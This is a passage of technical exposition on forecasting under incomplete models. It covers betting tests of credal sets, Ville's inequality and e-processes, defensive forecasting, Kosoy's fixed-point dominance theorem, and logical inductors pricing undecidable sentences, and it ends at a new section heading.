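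Gilboa and colleagues argue that, under an ignorant prior, a history's survival is no evidence in its favour, because some history was bound to survive. This is their answer to the objection that the Bayesian conjectures are treated unfairly, since each surviving history has predicted every year correctly while the pairs that now matter have predicted nothing before. They agree that Bayesian reasoning prevails under a well-informed prior. For example, if the agent is sure that prices move in a regular cycle and doubts only its length, and she is right, the true history keeps its original weight forever.

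The theorem describes where credence goes and shouldn't be read as a ranking of forecasters. In another of their examples, the agent correctly believes that the outcomes are independent with a probability of 1/4 or 3/4. Her Bayesian conjectures still lose credence, because any particular long history is extremely improbable even under the true probabilities. The model has no good way to credit a theory for being right about probabilities. Theory A illustrates the same weakness. If we represent it by the sequences in which nine copies in ten succeed in the long run, it is compatible with every finite record and every next bit, so the data could never refute it and it would never make a prediction.

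### Refuting an incomplete model by betting

Scoring a range directly is also hard. A scoring rule such as log loss is strictly proper, meaning that a forecaster expects the best score only when she reports her real opinion. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proved in 2012 that no rule that gives a single number can be strictly proper for imprecise probabilities. But one can still test a credal set by betting against it.

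The test uses Shafer and Vovk's betting game, with a trader who starts with a capital of 1 and again may not go into debt. He bets only at prices that the incomplete model fixes, so under every measure in the set, his capital cannot grow on average from one round to the next. Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville proved in 1939, limits how lucky he can be. Suppose he stops as soon as his capital reaches 100. His expected capital is then still at most 1. If he reaches 100 with probability r, his expected capital is at least 100r, so r is at most 1/100. In general, for any α between 0 and 1,

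P(the capital ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

This holds for every measure in the set at once. If the trader reaches 100, either the model is false or an event has occurred whose probability under the model is at most 1 in 100. He doesn't need to decide in advance how long to play, and he may look at the results after every round.

To test theory A, the trader waits for the first bit of each pair and then divides his capital equally between the two possible outcomes for the second. A share in a copy costs 0.9 and a share in a miss costs 0.1. A copy therefore multiplies his capital by 0.5/0.9 = 5/9, and a miss multiplies it by 0.5/0.1 = 5. Under theory A, the average multiplier is

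0.9 × 5/9 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.

After five copies and five misses, in any order, the trader has (5/9 × 5)⁵, or about 165, which is strong evidence against the copying rule. The calculation doesn't involve the first bits, so he never needs the missing probabilities for them that Bayes' rule requires.

On the typical record from the start of this subject, with 18 copies and 2 misses, the same trader would be left with about 0.0006, or 1/1,570. This is the inverse of the odds by which the second bits favour theory A over a fair coin. His loss alone doesn't prove theory A, since it shows only that he made a bad bet. But a second trader could test the claim that the second bits are fair coin tosses regardless of the first bits. If his money were multiplied by 1.8 for each copy and by 0.2 for each miss, he would end with about 1,570 and could reject that claim.

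A bet can also fail to expose a false theory. If copies really succeed eight times in ten, the first trader's capital shrinks in the long run, even though theory A is wrong. Multipliers of 8/9 and 2 would suit this case, but the capital would typically take about 100 pairs to reach 100. With the original bet, it takes about 9 pairs when copies succeed half the time. A trader who doesn't know which error to look for can put half of his money on each strategy. He will then always have at least half of what the better strategy alone would have given him.

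### When no single bet is safe

Statisticians call a hypothesis composite if it contains more than one measure. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) states the condition used above for such hypotheses, which is that the capital must be a supermartingale (a process that never grows on average) under every measure in the hypothesis. The hypothesis in *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data* (2026) is incomplete in much the same way as theory A. It fixes the average of each observation given the past, but doesn't assume that the observations, which lie between 0 and 1, are independent.

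For some composite hypotheses, no capital of this kind can grow. One example is the hypothesis that a coin has some fixed but unspecified bias. Suppose a trader's next bet multiplies his capital by a on heads and b on tails. If heads has probability h, the average multiplier is ha + (1 − h)b. This average must not exceed 1 for any h, however close to 1 or to 0, so neither a nor b can exceed 1. The trader's capital therefore cannot grow even during a long run of strictly alternating heads and tails, which would clearly count against the hypothesis.

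An e-process can register such evidence. *Betting on Bets* (2026) defines it as a process that is never negative and whose expected value is at most 1 under every measure in the hypothesis, whatever rule one uses to decide when to stop. It need not satisfy the condition round by round. For the coin, one can divide the probability of the data under a rival theory by their highest probability under any fixed bias. Suppose that under the rival theory each toss differs from the last with probability 0.9. Twenty alternating tosses then have a probability of 0.5 × 0.9¹⁹, or about 0.068, under the rival theory and at most 2⁻²⁰ under any fixed bias, so the ratio is about 71,000.

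This ratio is a valid measure of evidence because it never exceeds the capital of a trader who bets against one particular bias. *On E-Backtesting* (2026) notes that every e-process is bounded in this way, by a separate supermartingale for each measure in the hypothesis. Ville's inequality therefore still applies, so if the hypothesis is true, the ratio has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching 100.

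Expected payoffs also explain why this kind of test suits convex sets. If a bet has no expected gain under either of two measures, it has none under any weighted average of them, so it can't count as evidence against the average. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) prove a sharper version for a regulator who sells licences whose payoffs depend on test data from a company's AI model. She wants companies that break the rules to expect no profit from any licence, and every other company to expect a profit from at least one. She can arrange this exactly when the distributions of test data that count as violations form a credal set. Otherwise, a company might, for example, pass by switching at random between two forbidden models.

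## Market prices that no listed trader can beat

A coherent forecaster can still lose money steadily to customers who notice that her prices are wrong. If she knew in advance how many shares her customers would buy or sell at each price, she could look for a price at which they have nothing to gain. She could then use betting to make forecasts as well as to test them.

This approach suits partial theories because a trader can decline to bet whenever his theory makes no prediction. Theory A, for example, becomes a trader who buys shares in a copy if they cost less than 0.9, sells them if they cost more, and never bets on the first bits.

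### One event and two opinions

Suppose the event is rain tomorrow and p is the price of a share in it. A buyer holds that the probability is at least 0.7. He buys in proportion to the shortfall if p is below 0.7, and otherwise does nothing, because his opinion is compatible with any higher probability. A seller holds that the probability is at most 0.4, and sells in proportion to the excess if p is above 0.4. The buyer has a weight of 2 and the seller a weight of 1, so at prices between 0.4 and 0.7

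the buyer buys 2 × (0.7 − p) shares,

the seller sells 1 × (p − 0.4) shares.

These amounts are equal when p is 0.6. The buyer buys 0.2 shares from the seller, gaining 0.08 if it rains and losing 0.12 if it doesn't, and the seller's result is the reverse. The forecaster neither gains nor loses. At a price of 0.5, the buyer would want 0.4 shares and the seller would supply only 0.1. The forecaster would have to supply the other 0.3 and would lose 0.15 if it rained.

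The price of 0.6 is the average of the buyer's 0.7 and the other trader's 0.4, with the buyer's figure counted twice. With equal weights, the price would be 0.55. The weights therefore work rather like priors, although neither trader has a complete hypothesis.

The opinions can also be compatible. If the buyer holds "at least 0.7" and the seller "at most 0.8", nobody wants to trade at any price from 0.7 to 0.8, so the market, like coherence, leaves every price in that range open. The forecaster then needs a further rule to choose one.

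### Defensive forecasting

A general result for one yes-or-no event at a time dates from 2005 and comes from Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, in *Defensive Forecasting*. Let S(p) be the number of shares that all the traders together would buy at price p, with a negative number if they would sell on balance. If S varies continuously with p, the forecaster can always choose a price at which the traders as a group cannot win:

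- If S is zero at some price, she chooses that price.
- If S is positive at every price, she chooses 1, so the traders pay 1 for shares that pay at most 1.
- If S is negative at every price, she chooses 0, so the traders get nothing for shares that may cost them money.

There are no other cases, because a continuous function that is positive at one price and negative at another must be zero somewhere between them. The traders' combined capital changes by S(p) × (y − p), where y is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. This change is zero or less in all three cases. If the forecaster repeats the procedure every day, the traders' combined capital never rises. The proof assumes nothing about what produces the outcomes, so it holds even if an adversary sees each price before choosing the outcome.

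Vovk and colleagues find the price by repeated halving. They start with the interval from 0 to 1 and test its midpoint. If S is positive there, they discard the lower half, and otherwise the upper half. Ten steps narrow the price to within 0.001. With the two compatible opinions above, this procedure converges to 0.7, because it discards the upper half when nobody trades. If it discarded the lower half instead, it would converge to 0.8, and there is no reason in the traders' opinions to prefer either version.

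A forecaster who defeats a limited set of traders can still make terrible forecasts. Suppose the only trader checks whether the forecasts are right on average. He compares the number of rainy days so far with the sum of the forecasts, and he buys if the number of rainy days is larger and sells if it is smaller, whatever the price. The forecaster can defend herself by announcing 1 when he buys and 0 when he sells, and she may announce anything when the two totals are equal. The totals then never differ by more than 1. But if rainy and dry days alternate, starting with a rainy one, and she announces 0 whenever the totals are equal, she gives rain a probability of 0 before every rainy day and 1 before every dry day.

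Better traders look at the price as well. Forecasts are calibrated if, among the days on which the price of rain was about 0.3, it rained on about 30%, and likewise for every other price. One can assign a trader to each price level who bets only at nearby prices and only if the past errors there don't balance. Vovk and colleagues combined many such traders and simplified the result to a single equation, in which the forecaster looks for the price p that satisfies

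Σ K(p, pᵢ) × (yᵢ − pᵢ) = 0.

The sum is over past days i, where pᵢ is the forecast and yᵢ is the outcome. The factor K(p, pᵢ) = exp(−(p − pᵢ)²/4σ²) gives more weight to days when the forecast was close to p.

With σ = 0.01, this rule's forecasts on 1,000 random bits were almost indistinguishable from those of Laplace's rule. Vovk and colleagues then added 1,000 zeros followed by 1,000 ones. The new rule's forecasts fell fairly quickly once the zeros began, whereas Laplace's rule would still forecast about 1/4 at the end of the zeros. When the ones began, the new rule's forecasts started to rise but paused around 0.5, which would be the right forecast if the random bits were returning. The test used only one artificial sequence, so it shows how the rule behaves but not how well it would do in practice.

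Calibration is also not enough, because a constant forecast of 1/2 is perfectly calibrated if rainy and dry days alternate. Vovk uses this example in *Predictions as statements and decisions* (2006) to argue that tests should use other available information, such as whether the day's number is odd. A trader who believes that it rains on odd days and has no view about even days could make money from the constant forecast. Vovk also proves that, for a broad class of continuous tests, the total error each test measures grows no faster than the square root of the number of days, so the average error shrinks at least as fast as one over that square root.

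### Why bets must vary continuously with the price

Suppose a trader buys one share if the price is below 0.5 and sells one if it is 0.5 or higher. His order is never zero, and he can profit even at the extreme prices, since he buys at 0 and sells at 1. Suppose also that it rains exactly when the price is below 0.5. If the price is 0.4, he buys, it rains and he gains 0.6. If the price is 0.7, he sells, it stays dry and he gains 0.7. He gains at least 0.5 every day, whatever the forecaster does. The statistician Philip Dawid used a sequence of this kind to prove that no forecasting rule is calibrated on every sequence.

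This can happen without adversarial weather, because an event can depend on its own price. *Logical Induction* gives the example of a sentence that is true if and only if its market price is below 50 cents.

The remedy is to admit only traders whose orders change continuously with the price. Suppose the trader buys one share at prices up to 0.49, sells one at prices from 0.51, and at any price p in between buys (0.5 − p)/0.01 shares, where a negative number means he sells. He still buys below 0.5 and sells above it, but at exactly 0.5 he does nothing, so the forecaster can choose that price. *Logical Induction* interprets continuity as a limit on precision. A trader can see the prices, but a small enough change in them barely changes his orders.

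Dawid's sequence is still unpredictable. If the price stays at 0.5, every day is dry, so other traders will start to sell. That pushes the price slightly lower, and then it rains. With a full set of calibration traders, the prices converge to 0.5. Forecasts just below 0.5 are still always too low, and those at 0.5 or above are always too high, but neither the traders nor anyone else who measures prices with limited precision can detect this.

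A forecaster can choose her price at random to protect herself from abrupt traders too. Suppose she tosses a coin to decide between 0.499 and 0.501, and the weather cannot depend on the toss. A trader who buys below 0.5 and sells above it then buys at 0.499 or sells at 0.501. His average gain is 0.001 whether or not it rains, and she can make it smaller by moving the two prices closer together. Vovk (2007), in *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting*, showed that one can derive such randomised methods from the continuous one by replacing the traders' order at each price with an average over nearby prices, which removes the jumps. If there are finitely many possible outcomes, the forecaster needs to randomise among at most as many forecasts as there are outcomes.

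### Forecasts about everything at once

Kosoy extends the method from the price of one event to a probability measure over entire infinite sequences of observations. Let μ be the forecast and x the sequence that actually occurs. A bet is a function β(μ, x) that gives a number for each forecast and each sequence and varies continuously with both. Its payoff is its value minus the value that the forecaster expected:

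payoff = β(μ, x) − E_μ[β(μ, ·)],

where E_μ is the expected value under μ. One can think of β as the final worth of a portfolio and of the expected value as its price.

For a share in rain, β is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. If μ gives rain a probability of 0.6, the payoff is 0.4 if it rains and −0.6 if it doesn't. For the buyer from the earlier example, β is 2 × max(0, 0.7 − μ(rain)) if it rains and 0 otherwise. The expected payoff of any bet is zero under μ, so the forecaster regards every bet as fair. A trader who has no opinion chooses a β that is the same for every x, so his payoff is zero whatever happens.

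A trader is a rule that determines a bet each day from the past observations, the past forecasts and today's forecast. The bet may change abruptly with the past observations and forecasts, but it must vary continuously with today's forecast, because the forecaster has to take the trader's response into account when choosing that forecast.

Taking all the prices from a single measure keeps them coherent. Suppose one trader believes the probability of rain is at least 0.7 and another believes the probability of dry weather is at least 0.5. If the forecaster priced the two shares separately, she could settle at 0.7 and 0.5, where neither trader buys. But those prices total 1.2, so someone else could make a Dutch book. If the prices must come from one measure, they are p and 1 − p. The traders then buy 0.7 − p shares in rain and p − 0.5 shares in dry weather, and these amounts are equal when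 p is 0.6. At that price each trader holds 0.1 shares, and together they have paid 0.1 for a portfolio that pays 0.1 in any weather.

The original construction in *Logical Induction* prices sentences separately and relies on traders to exploit such mismatches. In this example, a trader could sell equal amounts of both shares, in proportion to how far their total price exceeds 1. With a weight of 1, this trader would bring the prices down to about 0.63 and 0.43 and make a small, certain profit every day at the other traders' expense.

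### The fixed-point lemma

Kosoy's central lemma concerns any single bet β, including the combined bet of many traders. It states that there is always a forecast μ that gives positive probability only to outcomes at which β(μ, ·) has its largest value. (For infinite spaces, the exact condition is that the support of μ lies among these outcomes.)

The bet cannot make money against such a forecast. The expected value of β under the forecast is its maximum, so the price of the portfolio equals the most it can be worth. The payoff β(μ, x) − max β(μ, ·) is therefore zero or negative for every x. The three cases for a single event follow from this. For example, if the traders would buy at every price, the combined bet is worth most if the event occurs, so the forecast gives the event probability 1.

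The difficulty is that μ appears twice. The forecast has to sit on the best outcomes for the bet, but which outcomes are best depends on the forecast. To deal with this, let K(μ) be the set of all probability measures that sit entirely on the outcomes at which β(μ, ·) is largest. We need a μ that belongs to its own set K(μ). The Kakutani–Glicksberg–Fan theorem guarantees one if K has three properties and the set of all probability measures is convex and compact. (It is compact because the space of outcomes is. This covers sequences of observations with finitely many possible values, or with values in a closed interval.)

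- K(μ) is never empty. A continuous function on a compact space has a largest value, and the measure that gives probability 1 to an outcome with that value belongs to K(μ).
- K(μ) is convex. If two measures sit entirely on the best outcomes, so does any weighted average of them.
- K has a closed graph. Suppose the forecasts μ₁, μ₂, … converge to μ, the measures ν₁, ν₂, … converge to ν, and each νᵢ belongs to K(μᵢ). Then the expected value of β(μᵢ, ·) under νᵢ equals the maximum of β(μᵢ, ·). Because β is continuous, both sides converge to the corresponding quantities for μ and ν. They are therefore equal in the limit too, so ν belongs to K(μ).

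This completes the proof. The third property fails for the trader who switches at 0.5, because rain is always the best outcome for his bet as the price approaches 0.5 from below, but dry weather is the best outcome at 0.5 itself.

After each observation, the forecaster applies the lemma to the sequences that begin with everything she has seen so far. Kosoy also proves that the forecaster can choose among the possible fixed points in a measurable way, so the probability that her forecasts converge is well defined.

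### Debts and budgets

The lemma protects the forecaster against the traders' combined bet, but one trader can still win. If a bad trader loses a large amount, a good trader can gain the same amount while their total stays at zero, and the prices may never improve. Kosoy therefore needs to limit how much each trader can lose.

A trader's winnings aren't straightforward to define, because some of his bets may concern events years away. At any time, we can add up the payoffs of all his bets so far under each possible continuation of the observations. The smallest total is his worst case and the largest is his best case. A forecaster dominates a trader if the trader cannot make unlimited profit with limited debt. That is, on every sequence of observations where his worst case stays above some fixed level, his best case stays below some fixed level.

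The condition on debt is necessary because, without it, a trader could make unlimited profit even when the prices are right. For example, a gambler who bets on a fair coin at the correct price of 0.5, starting with a stake of 1 and doubling it after every loss until he wins, gains 1 in each round of betting. His total profit grows without limit, but seven losses in a row cost him 127, and longer runs will eventually take his debt past any limit.

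To limit a trader's losses, Kosoy gives him a budget b. He bets as before as long as he can afford it. If a bet could lose more than he has left, he scales it down by multiplying it by

1 / max(1, L),

where L is the largest ratio, over all possible continuations, of what the bet would lose to what remains of the budget. For example, a trader with a budget of 1 who has already lost 0.9 has 0.1 left. If his next bet could lose 0.3, L is 3 and he makes only a third of the bet. Once the original trader's worst case has reached −b, the trader with the budget stops for good. The factor varies continuously with the forecast, so the lemma still applies to the scaled bet.

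A fixed budget could stop a good trader that starts badly. Kosoy therefore makes many copies of each trader, with budgets 1, 2, 3 and so on, and gives the copy with budget b a weight of 1/b³. Together, a trader's copies can lose at most Σ b × 1/b³ = π²/6, or about 1.64.

Suppose the same two traders bet on rain every day and it rains on 70% of days. At a price of 0.6, the seller loses 0.02 a day on average, so his copy with a budget of 1 lasts about 50 days. His remaining copies have about 17% of his original weight, and the price rises to about 0.68. After his copy with a budget of 2 also stops, the price is about 0.69. The later steps take longer because the seller loses less per day as the price approaches 0.7. His influence never disappears completely, so he could still profit if the climate changed.

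### One forecaster for a whole list of traders

The last step combines a list of traders into a single pool. The list may be infinite, as long as its members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Trader k gets a weight of 1/k², in addition to the weights for the trader's budgets, and joins the market on day k, so only finitely many traders are active on any day. The pool can never lose more than (π²/6)², or about 2.71. The forecaster applies the lemma to the pool's combined bet every day, so the pool's total winnings never exceed zero.

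Now suppose that trader k's debt always stays below b. His copy with budget b never has to scale down a bet, so it wins exactly what he wins. In the pool, its winnings count with a weight of 1/(k²b³). The rest of the pool can lose at most 2.71, and the total is never positive, so

trader k's winnings ≤ 2.71 × k² × b³,

if his account starts on the day he joins. This is a finite limit, so the forecaster dominates him. The same argument applies to every trader on the list, which proves Kosoy's theorem that for any countable list of traders, one forecaster dominates them all.

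The limit on winnings is much lower for traders near the top of the list. The first trader can never win more than 2.71 if his debt stays below 1, but the limit for the tenth trader is about 7,300 if his debt stays below 3. The forecaster's choice of order and weights therefore affects how long a good trader may have to wait before the prices reflect his opinion. The wait can be infinite only if the forecaster leaves him off the list.

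Suppose the trader for theory A sees each first bit and then buys 0.9 − p shares in a copy at price p, or sells if this is negative. A Bayesian mixture of the completed theory A and theory B prices a copy at about 0.5, so he would buy 0.4 shares per pair and gain 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 on average. If he were first on the list with a debt below 1, he would reach the limit of 2.71 after about 17 pairs. A dominating forecaster therefore cannot keep the price at 0.5 for much longer than that. This holds even if no hypothesis can predict the first bits.

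The theorem limits only what traders on the list can win, so a pattern that none of them bets on can remain in the forecasts' errors indefinitely. The list cannot include a trader for every conceivable opinion, because an uncountable set of positive weights cannot have a finite total. A countable list can still approximate uncountably many opinions. For example, the traders for rational values of c come arbitrarily close to every claim of the form "the probability is at least c".

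### From neutral measures to incomplete models

Mathematicians knew the fixed-point idea well before they described it as a market. Vovk traces it to Leonid Levin, who in 1976 studied tests that give a number to each combination of outcome and forecast. A large number counts against the forecast, and the numbers for any forecast average at most 1 under that forecast. Levin proved that for every such test that meets a mild continuity condition, there is a forecast for which no outcome gets a number above 1. For a universal test, which is at least as sensitive as every other up to a constant factor, this forecast is a "neutral" measure, under which every outcome counts as random.

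Akimichi Takemura adapted the result to betting games in 2004, and *Defensive Forecasting* gave the short proof for one event. *Defensive forecasting for linear protocols*, also from 2005, extended it from single probabilities to vector forecasts. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra had already achieved calibrated forecasting without using Levin's idea.

*Logical Induction* applied the method to sentences of logic in 2016, using a list of every trader whose strategy a computer can work out in polynomial time. In *Universal inductors*, Scott Garrabrant, one of its authors, then proposed a variant whose prices form a probability distribution over infinite strings of bits at every stage, not just in the limit. One can therefore condition the distribution on a set of axioms at any time and use the same universal inductor for different theories. Garrabrant stated the variant's properties without proofs,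 and *What are universal inductors again* was later written to supply the construction. He left open how much two universal inductors can disagree in the limit, including whether each must give every finite string at least some fixed fraction of the probability that the other gives it.

*A measure-theoretic generalization of logical induction* (Kosoy, 2017) replaced sentences and bits with points of any compact space, such as sequences of real numbers between 0 and 1. This version handles expected values directly, whereas *Logical Induction* had to construct them from probabilities. The later paper on incomplete models adapted it to random observations that arrive one at a time.

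### What the construction leaves uncomputed

Kosoy's two versions deliberately ignore computation. The fixed-point theorem guarantees that a suitable forecast exists, but it doesn't provide a way to find it. *Logical Induction* does provide a way to find suitable prices. It proves that they exist by considering an adjustment that raises each price by the number of shares traders want to buy, lowers it by the number they want to sell, and keeps it between 0 and 1. Any prices that this adjustment leaves unchanged are suitable, but repeating the adjustment may never reach them. In the market for rain, with weights of 2 and 1, a starting price of 0.5 moves to 0.8, then to 0.4, then to 1, and then keeps alternating between 0.4 and 1 without approaching the suitable price of 0.6.

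Repeated halving solves this for one event, but not for many at once. The algorithm in *Logical Induction* instead searches through all possible lists of rational prices until it finds one at which the pool can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ on day n. The pool's total gain then never exceeds 1, which is enough for the proof. The search always ends, but it is too slow to be practical, since 20 sentences priced to the nearest cent give about 10⁴⁰ lists to check.

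If the traders are unrestricted, even a slow search may be impossible. Vovk reports a proof by Péter Gács that no neutral measure is computable, but adds that in a wide class of forecasting games, for any computable betting test there is a computable forecasting strategy that defeats it.

A simple case shows why Kosoy's forecaster can be uncomputable too. Suppose no program can produce a certain infinite string of bits, and a trader always bets that the next bit will follow this string, buying 1 − p shares at price p. If the observations follow the string, he gains (1 − p)² each time and never loses. A forecaster who dominates him must therefore let p approach 1, so from some point on she always gives the correct next bit a probability above 1/2. If her forecasts were computable, a program could start with the string up to that point and keep adding the bit with the higher forecast probability.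 It would produce the whole string, which is impossible.

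## Pricing statements that a logical theory never settles

A forecaster who sells a share that pays 1 if it rains tomorrow will soon know whether she has to pay. But if she sells a share in the continuum hypothesis and accepts only proofs from the standard axioms of set theory, she will never know, because those axioms neither prove nor refute it. Nobody will collect the 1, so it is unclear what the share is worth or how its price could be wrong. *Logical Induction* still prices such sentences with a market, by changing how it counts a trader's winnings.

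### Counting winnings in every remaining world

The market uses a theory, such as Peano arithmetic, and a list of its theorems that grows every day. For example, the list on day n might contain every theorem with a proof of at most n characters. A world is an assignment of true or false to every sentence that respects "not", "and" and "or". A world remains possible on day n if every sentence on that day's list is true in it.

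At first, a world can make "Every number has property F" true and "7 has property F" false, because the definition of a world has no rules for "every" and the first sentence counts as a single unit. Such a world is ruled out once a theorem connecting the two sentences appears on the list. Every conflict between a world and the theory eventually shows up on the list, so the only worlds that are never ruled out are the theory's completions.

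A trader's worth in a world is his cash plus 1 for each share he holds in a sentence that the world makes true, minus 1 for each such share he has sold without owning it. He exploits the market if his worth, over all days and all the worlds that remain on each day, never falls below some fixed level but has no upper limit. A market is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader exploits it. A trader is polynomial-time if a computer can work out his orders for day n in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, suggests that such prices could be useful to a program that has to deal with an unfamiliar one, since it may need some degree of confidence about what the other will do before a proof is available.

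Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.5, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, then on day 9 he is still down 4.5 in some worlds. From day 10 on, every share is worth 1 in every remaining world, so he is up 5 that day and exploits the market by gaining another 0.5 each day after.

A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose the theory proves "A or B" but proves neither A nor B. A trader buys ten shares in A at 0.2 and ten in B at 0.3, for a total of 5. Once "A or B" is on the list of proved sentences, his shares are worth at least 10 in every world consistent with that list. His profit is then at least 5 in each of those worlds, even though the shares may never pay out.

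We count a trader's worth in every remaining world. Suppose he sells shares in an undecidable sentence at 0.3 every day. He is up 0.3 per share in worlds where the sentence is false and down 0.7 per share in worlds where it is true. Worlds of both kinds always remain, so his possible debt grows with every sale, and he doesn't exploit the market. A simpler rule would count a share as worthless until a proof appears, but then he could keep the money from every sale with no risk. The forecaster would have to lower the price to 0, and do the same for the sentence's negation, so prices would measure only the chance of a proof.

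### What computable prices require

Kosoy's forecaster defeats any countable list of traders, but its forecasts may be uncomputable. *Logical Induction* avoids this by making every part of the market finite on each day. An algorithm lists the traders by pairing every program with every polynomial time limit, so the list includes every polynomial-time trader. If a program exceeds its limit or outputs something that isn't an order, its trader doesn't trade that day.

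Traders submit formulas instead of fixed orders, so that the forecaster can calculate what they would buy at any prices she considers. They may build these formulas from fractions and past and present prices, using addition, multiplication, the larger of two numbers, and a form of division whose divisor is always at least 1. All such formulas are continuous. On any day, the active traders' formulas mention only finitely many sentences, so the forecaster needs only finitely many prices. When she enforces the traders' budgets, she needs to distinguish worlds only by which of the sentences traded so far are true in them, so she has finitely many combinations of truth values to check.

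The copy of trader k with budget b has a weight of 2^(−k−b), and the copies' weighted losses total at most 2. The forecaster chooses prices that keep the pool's total gain below 1, so a single copy's weighted winnings are less than 3. The copy can therefore win less than 3 × 2^(k+b).

A program can therefore calculate every day's prices. This doesn't contradict the result that no program can compute a coherent prior for Peano arithmetic, because the prices on any given day may be incoherent.

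### The price of one undecidable sentence

If the theory neither proves nor refutes a sentence G, then on every day G is true in some of the remaining worlds and false in others.

The price of G must converge. Suppose it fell below 0.4 infinitely often and also rose above 0.6 infinitely often. A trader could repeatedly buy a share when the price was below 0.4 and sell it when the price was above 0.6, gaining at least 0.2 each time. He would never need to know whether G was true, and his net loss would never exceed 0.4. He must limit his holdings, however. If he bought 10 shares before selling, then 100, then 1,000, he would still profit from each batch, but his possible debt would have no limit. In the full proof, his orders also change gradually around the two thresholds so that they are continuous.

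The limiting prices must also be consistent with one another. Suppose the price of G settled at 0.5 and the price of "not G" at 0.3. A trader could buy one share of each every day for 0.8. In every remaining world exactly one of the two is worth 1, so he would gain 0.2 a day. Similar trades enforce Gaifman's three conditions for coherence, including a price of 1 for every provable sentence and 0 for every refutable one. The limiting prices therefore form a probability measure over the theory's completions.

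So far, the price of G could still be 0 or 1. It cannot tend to 0, because a trader could then exploit the market by buying one share when the price first falls below 1/2, another when it first falls below 1/4, another below 1/8, and so on. He would eventually buy as many shares as we like, but never spend more than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. In the worlds where G is true, he would be up more than 9 after ten purchases and more than 999 after a thousand. Some of these worlds always remain, so his worth would have no upper limit. If the theory refuted G, all these worlds would disappear on the day the refutation reached the list, and he would lose at most 1. This is why the price of a refutable sentence can tend to 0.

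A symmetric argument shows that the price cannot converge to 1. The trader sells one share when the price first rises above 1/2, another when it rises above 3/4, another above 7/8, and so on. In worlds where G is true, he pays 1 for each share, so he loses less than 1/2 on the first, less than 1/4 on the second, and less than 1 in total. In worlds where G is false, he keeps all the money he received, and that total grows without limit as he sells more shares.

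As a result, some true sentences never reach a price of 1. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. A logical inductor for Peano arithmetic therefore gives the consistency statement a limiting price below 1, although most mathematicians are confident that it is true.

These guarantees hold only in the limit. A logical inductor remains a logical inductor if every price is set to 0 on day 23, because a trader can win only a limited amount from one day of bad prices.

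### Whole theories, simple sentences and unknown bits

Giving each of infinitely many axioms a positive price does not ensure a positive price for all of them together. If the axioms were independent and each had a price of 1/2, the first 20 together would have a price of less than one in a million, and the whole set would have a probability of 0. *Logical Induction* rules this out with a stronger result called uniform non-dogmatism. For any sequence of sentences that a program can list and that is consistent with the theory, there is a fixed number above 0 that none of their limiting prices falls below. If the nth sentence is "the first n axioms of set theory all hold", this gives set theory as a whole a positive probability, provided it is consistent.

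Another result ties the price of a single sentence to its complexity. Let κ(φ) be the length in bits of the shortest input that makes a fixed universal computer print the sentence φ. There is a positive constant C such that

P∞(φ) ≥ C × 2^(−κ(φ)) if the theory doesn't refute φ,

P∞(φ) ≤ 1 − C × 2^(−κ(φ)) if the theory doesn't prove φ,

where P∞ is the limiting price. A sentence with a complexity of 10 bits thus has a lower bound about a million times higher than one with 30 bits. A long sentence can still be simple in this sense, because a short program can print the first million axioms of set theory joined by "and". The constant C is the same for all sentences, but without its value the theorem gives no actual number for any of them.

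The market's prices can also be used to predict data. Suppose we add symbols b₁, b₂, b₃, … to the language, each standing for an unknown bit, and the theory has no axioms about them. For any finite string, the limiting price of "the bits begin with this string" is at least a fixed fraction of the probability that Solomonoff's mixture M gives to the string. M's main guarantees follow from a bound of this kind, so the limiting prices share them. The limiting prices for all strings of a given length also sum to 1, whereas M's probabilities can sum to less.

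The reverse bound fails because the market gives some sets of sequences much more probability than M does. For example, each bit can stand for the truth value of a different sentence of arithmetic. The market then gives positive probability to the set of sequences that describe completions of Peano arithmetic, by uniform non-dogmatism. M gives this set probability 0, since otherwise a program with access to coin tosses could produce a completion with positive probability, which is impossible.

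### What the criterion leaves arbitrary

The criterion puts quite strict limits on the prices of long sequences of provable sentences. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2. The theory has no general proof of this, but it does have a proof for each input n. Finding that proof by running the program may take far longer than n days. *Logical Induction* proves that the price of "the output for n is 0, 1 or 2" on day n still tends to 1 as n grows. If it kept dropping below 0.9, a trader could repeatedly buy a share, wait for the proof and gain at least 0.1, with only one unsettled share at a time. The market also gives a price of about 0.1 to claims that some very distant digit of π is a 7, if these digits show no pattern that a trader could use.

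By contrast, the criterion fixes almost nothing about the limiting price of a single undecidable sentence. In the construction above, the price depends on the order of the traders in the list. Suppose a trader spends 1 on shares in G if the price falls to 0.01. It gets 100 shares and gains 99 in the worlds where G is true. If the trader is first on the list, its copy with a budget of 1 cannot win as much as 12, so the price can never fall to 0.01. If it is tenth, the limit is 6,144, which does not prevent the price from falling that far.

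*Logical Induction* proves that conditioning a logical inductor on a statement S produces a logical inductor for the theory with S added as an axiom, which shows how far the limit can move. The conditional price of φ given S is the price of "φ and S" divided by the price of S, capped at 1 because early prices can be incoherent enough to push the ratio higher. For example, if "φ and S" is priced at 0.12 and S at 0.01, the ratio is 12.

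Now let d be a sentence about the new symbols, which the theory leaves unconstrained, and suppose we condition on "G or d". This extra axiom has no consequences for the original sentences, because making d true always satisfies it. The conditional prices of the original sentences therefore still form a logical inductor for the original theory, but they make G more probable. For example, if G and d were independent and each had a limiting price of 1/2, "G or d" would have a price of 3/4, and the price of G would rise to (1/2)/(3/4) = 2/3. If d instead required ten unknown bits all to be 1, with a price of 1/1,024, the price of G would rise to about 0.999. Conditioning on "(not G) or d" would instead lower it to about 0.001.

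Choosing an improbable enough d can bring the price of any undecidable sentence arbitrarily close to 0 or 1 without adding any information about the sentence. Norton's confederate did much the same to the probability that the art thief was in Boston. A limiting price therefore depends on the particular market, and another market that meets the same criterion may give a very different price. How much two markets' prices can differ over infinitely many sentences is close to the question that Garrabrant left open about universal inductors.

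### Betting on a game instead of a proof

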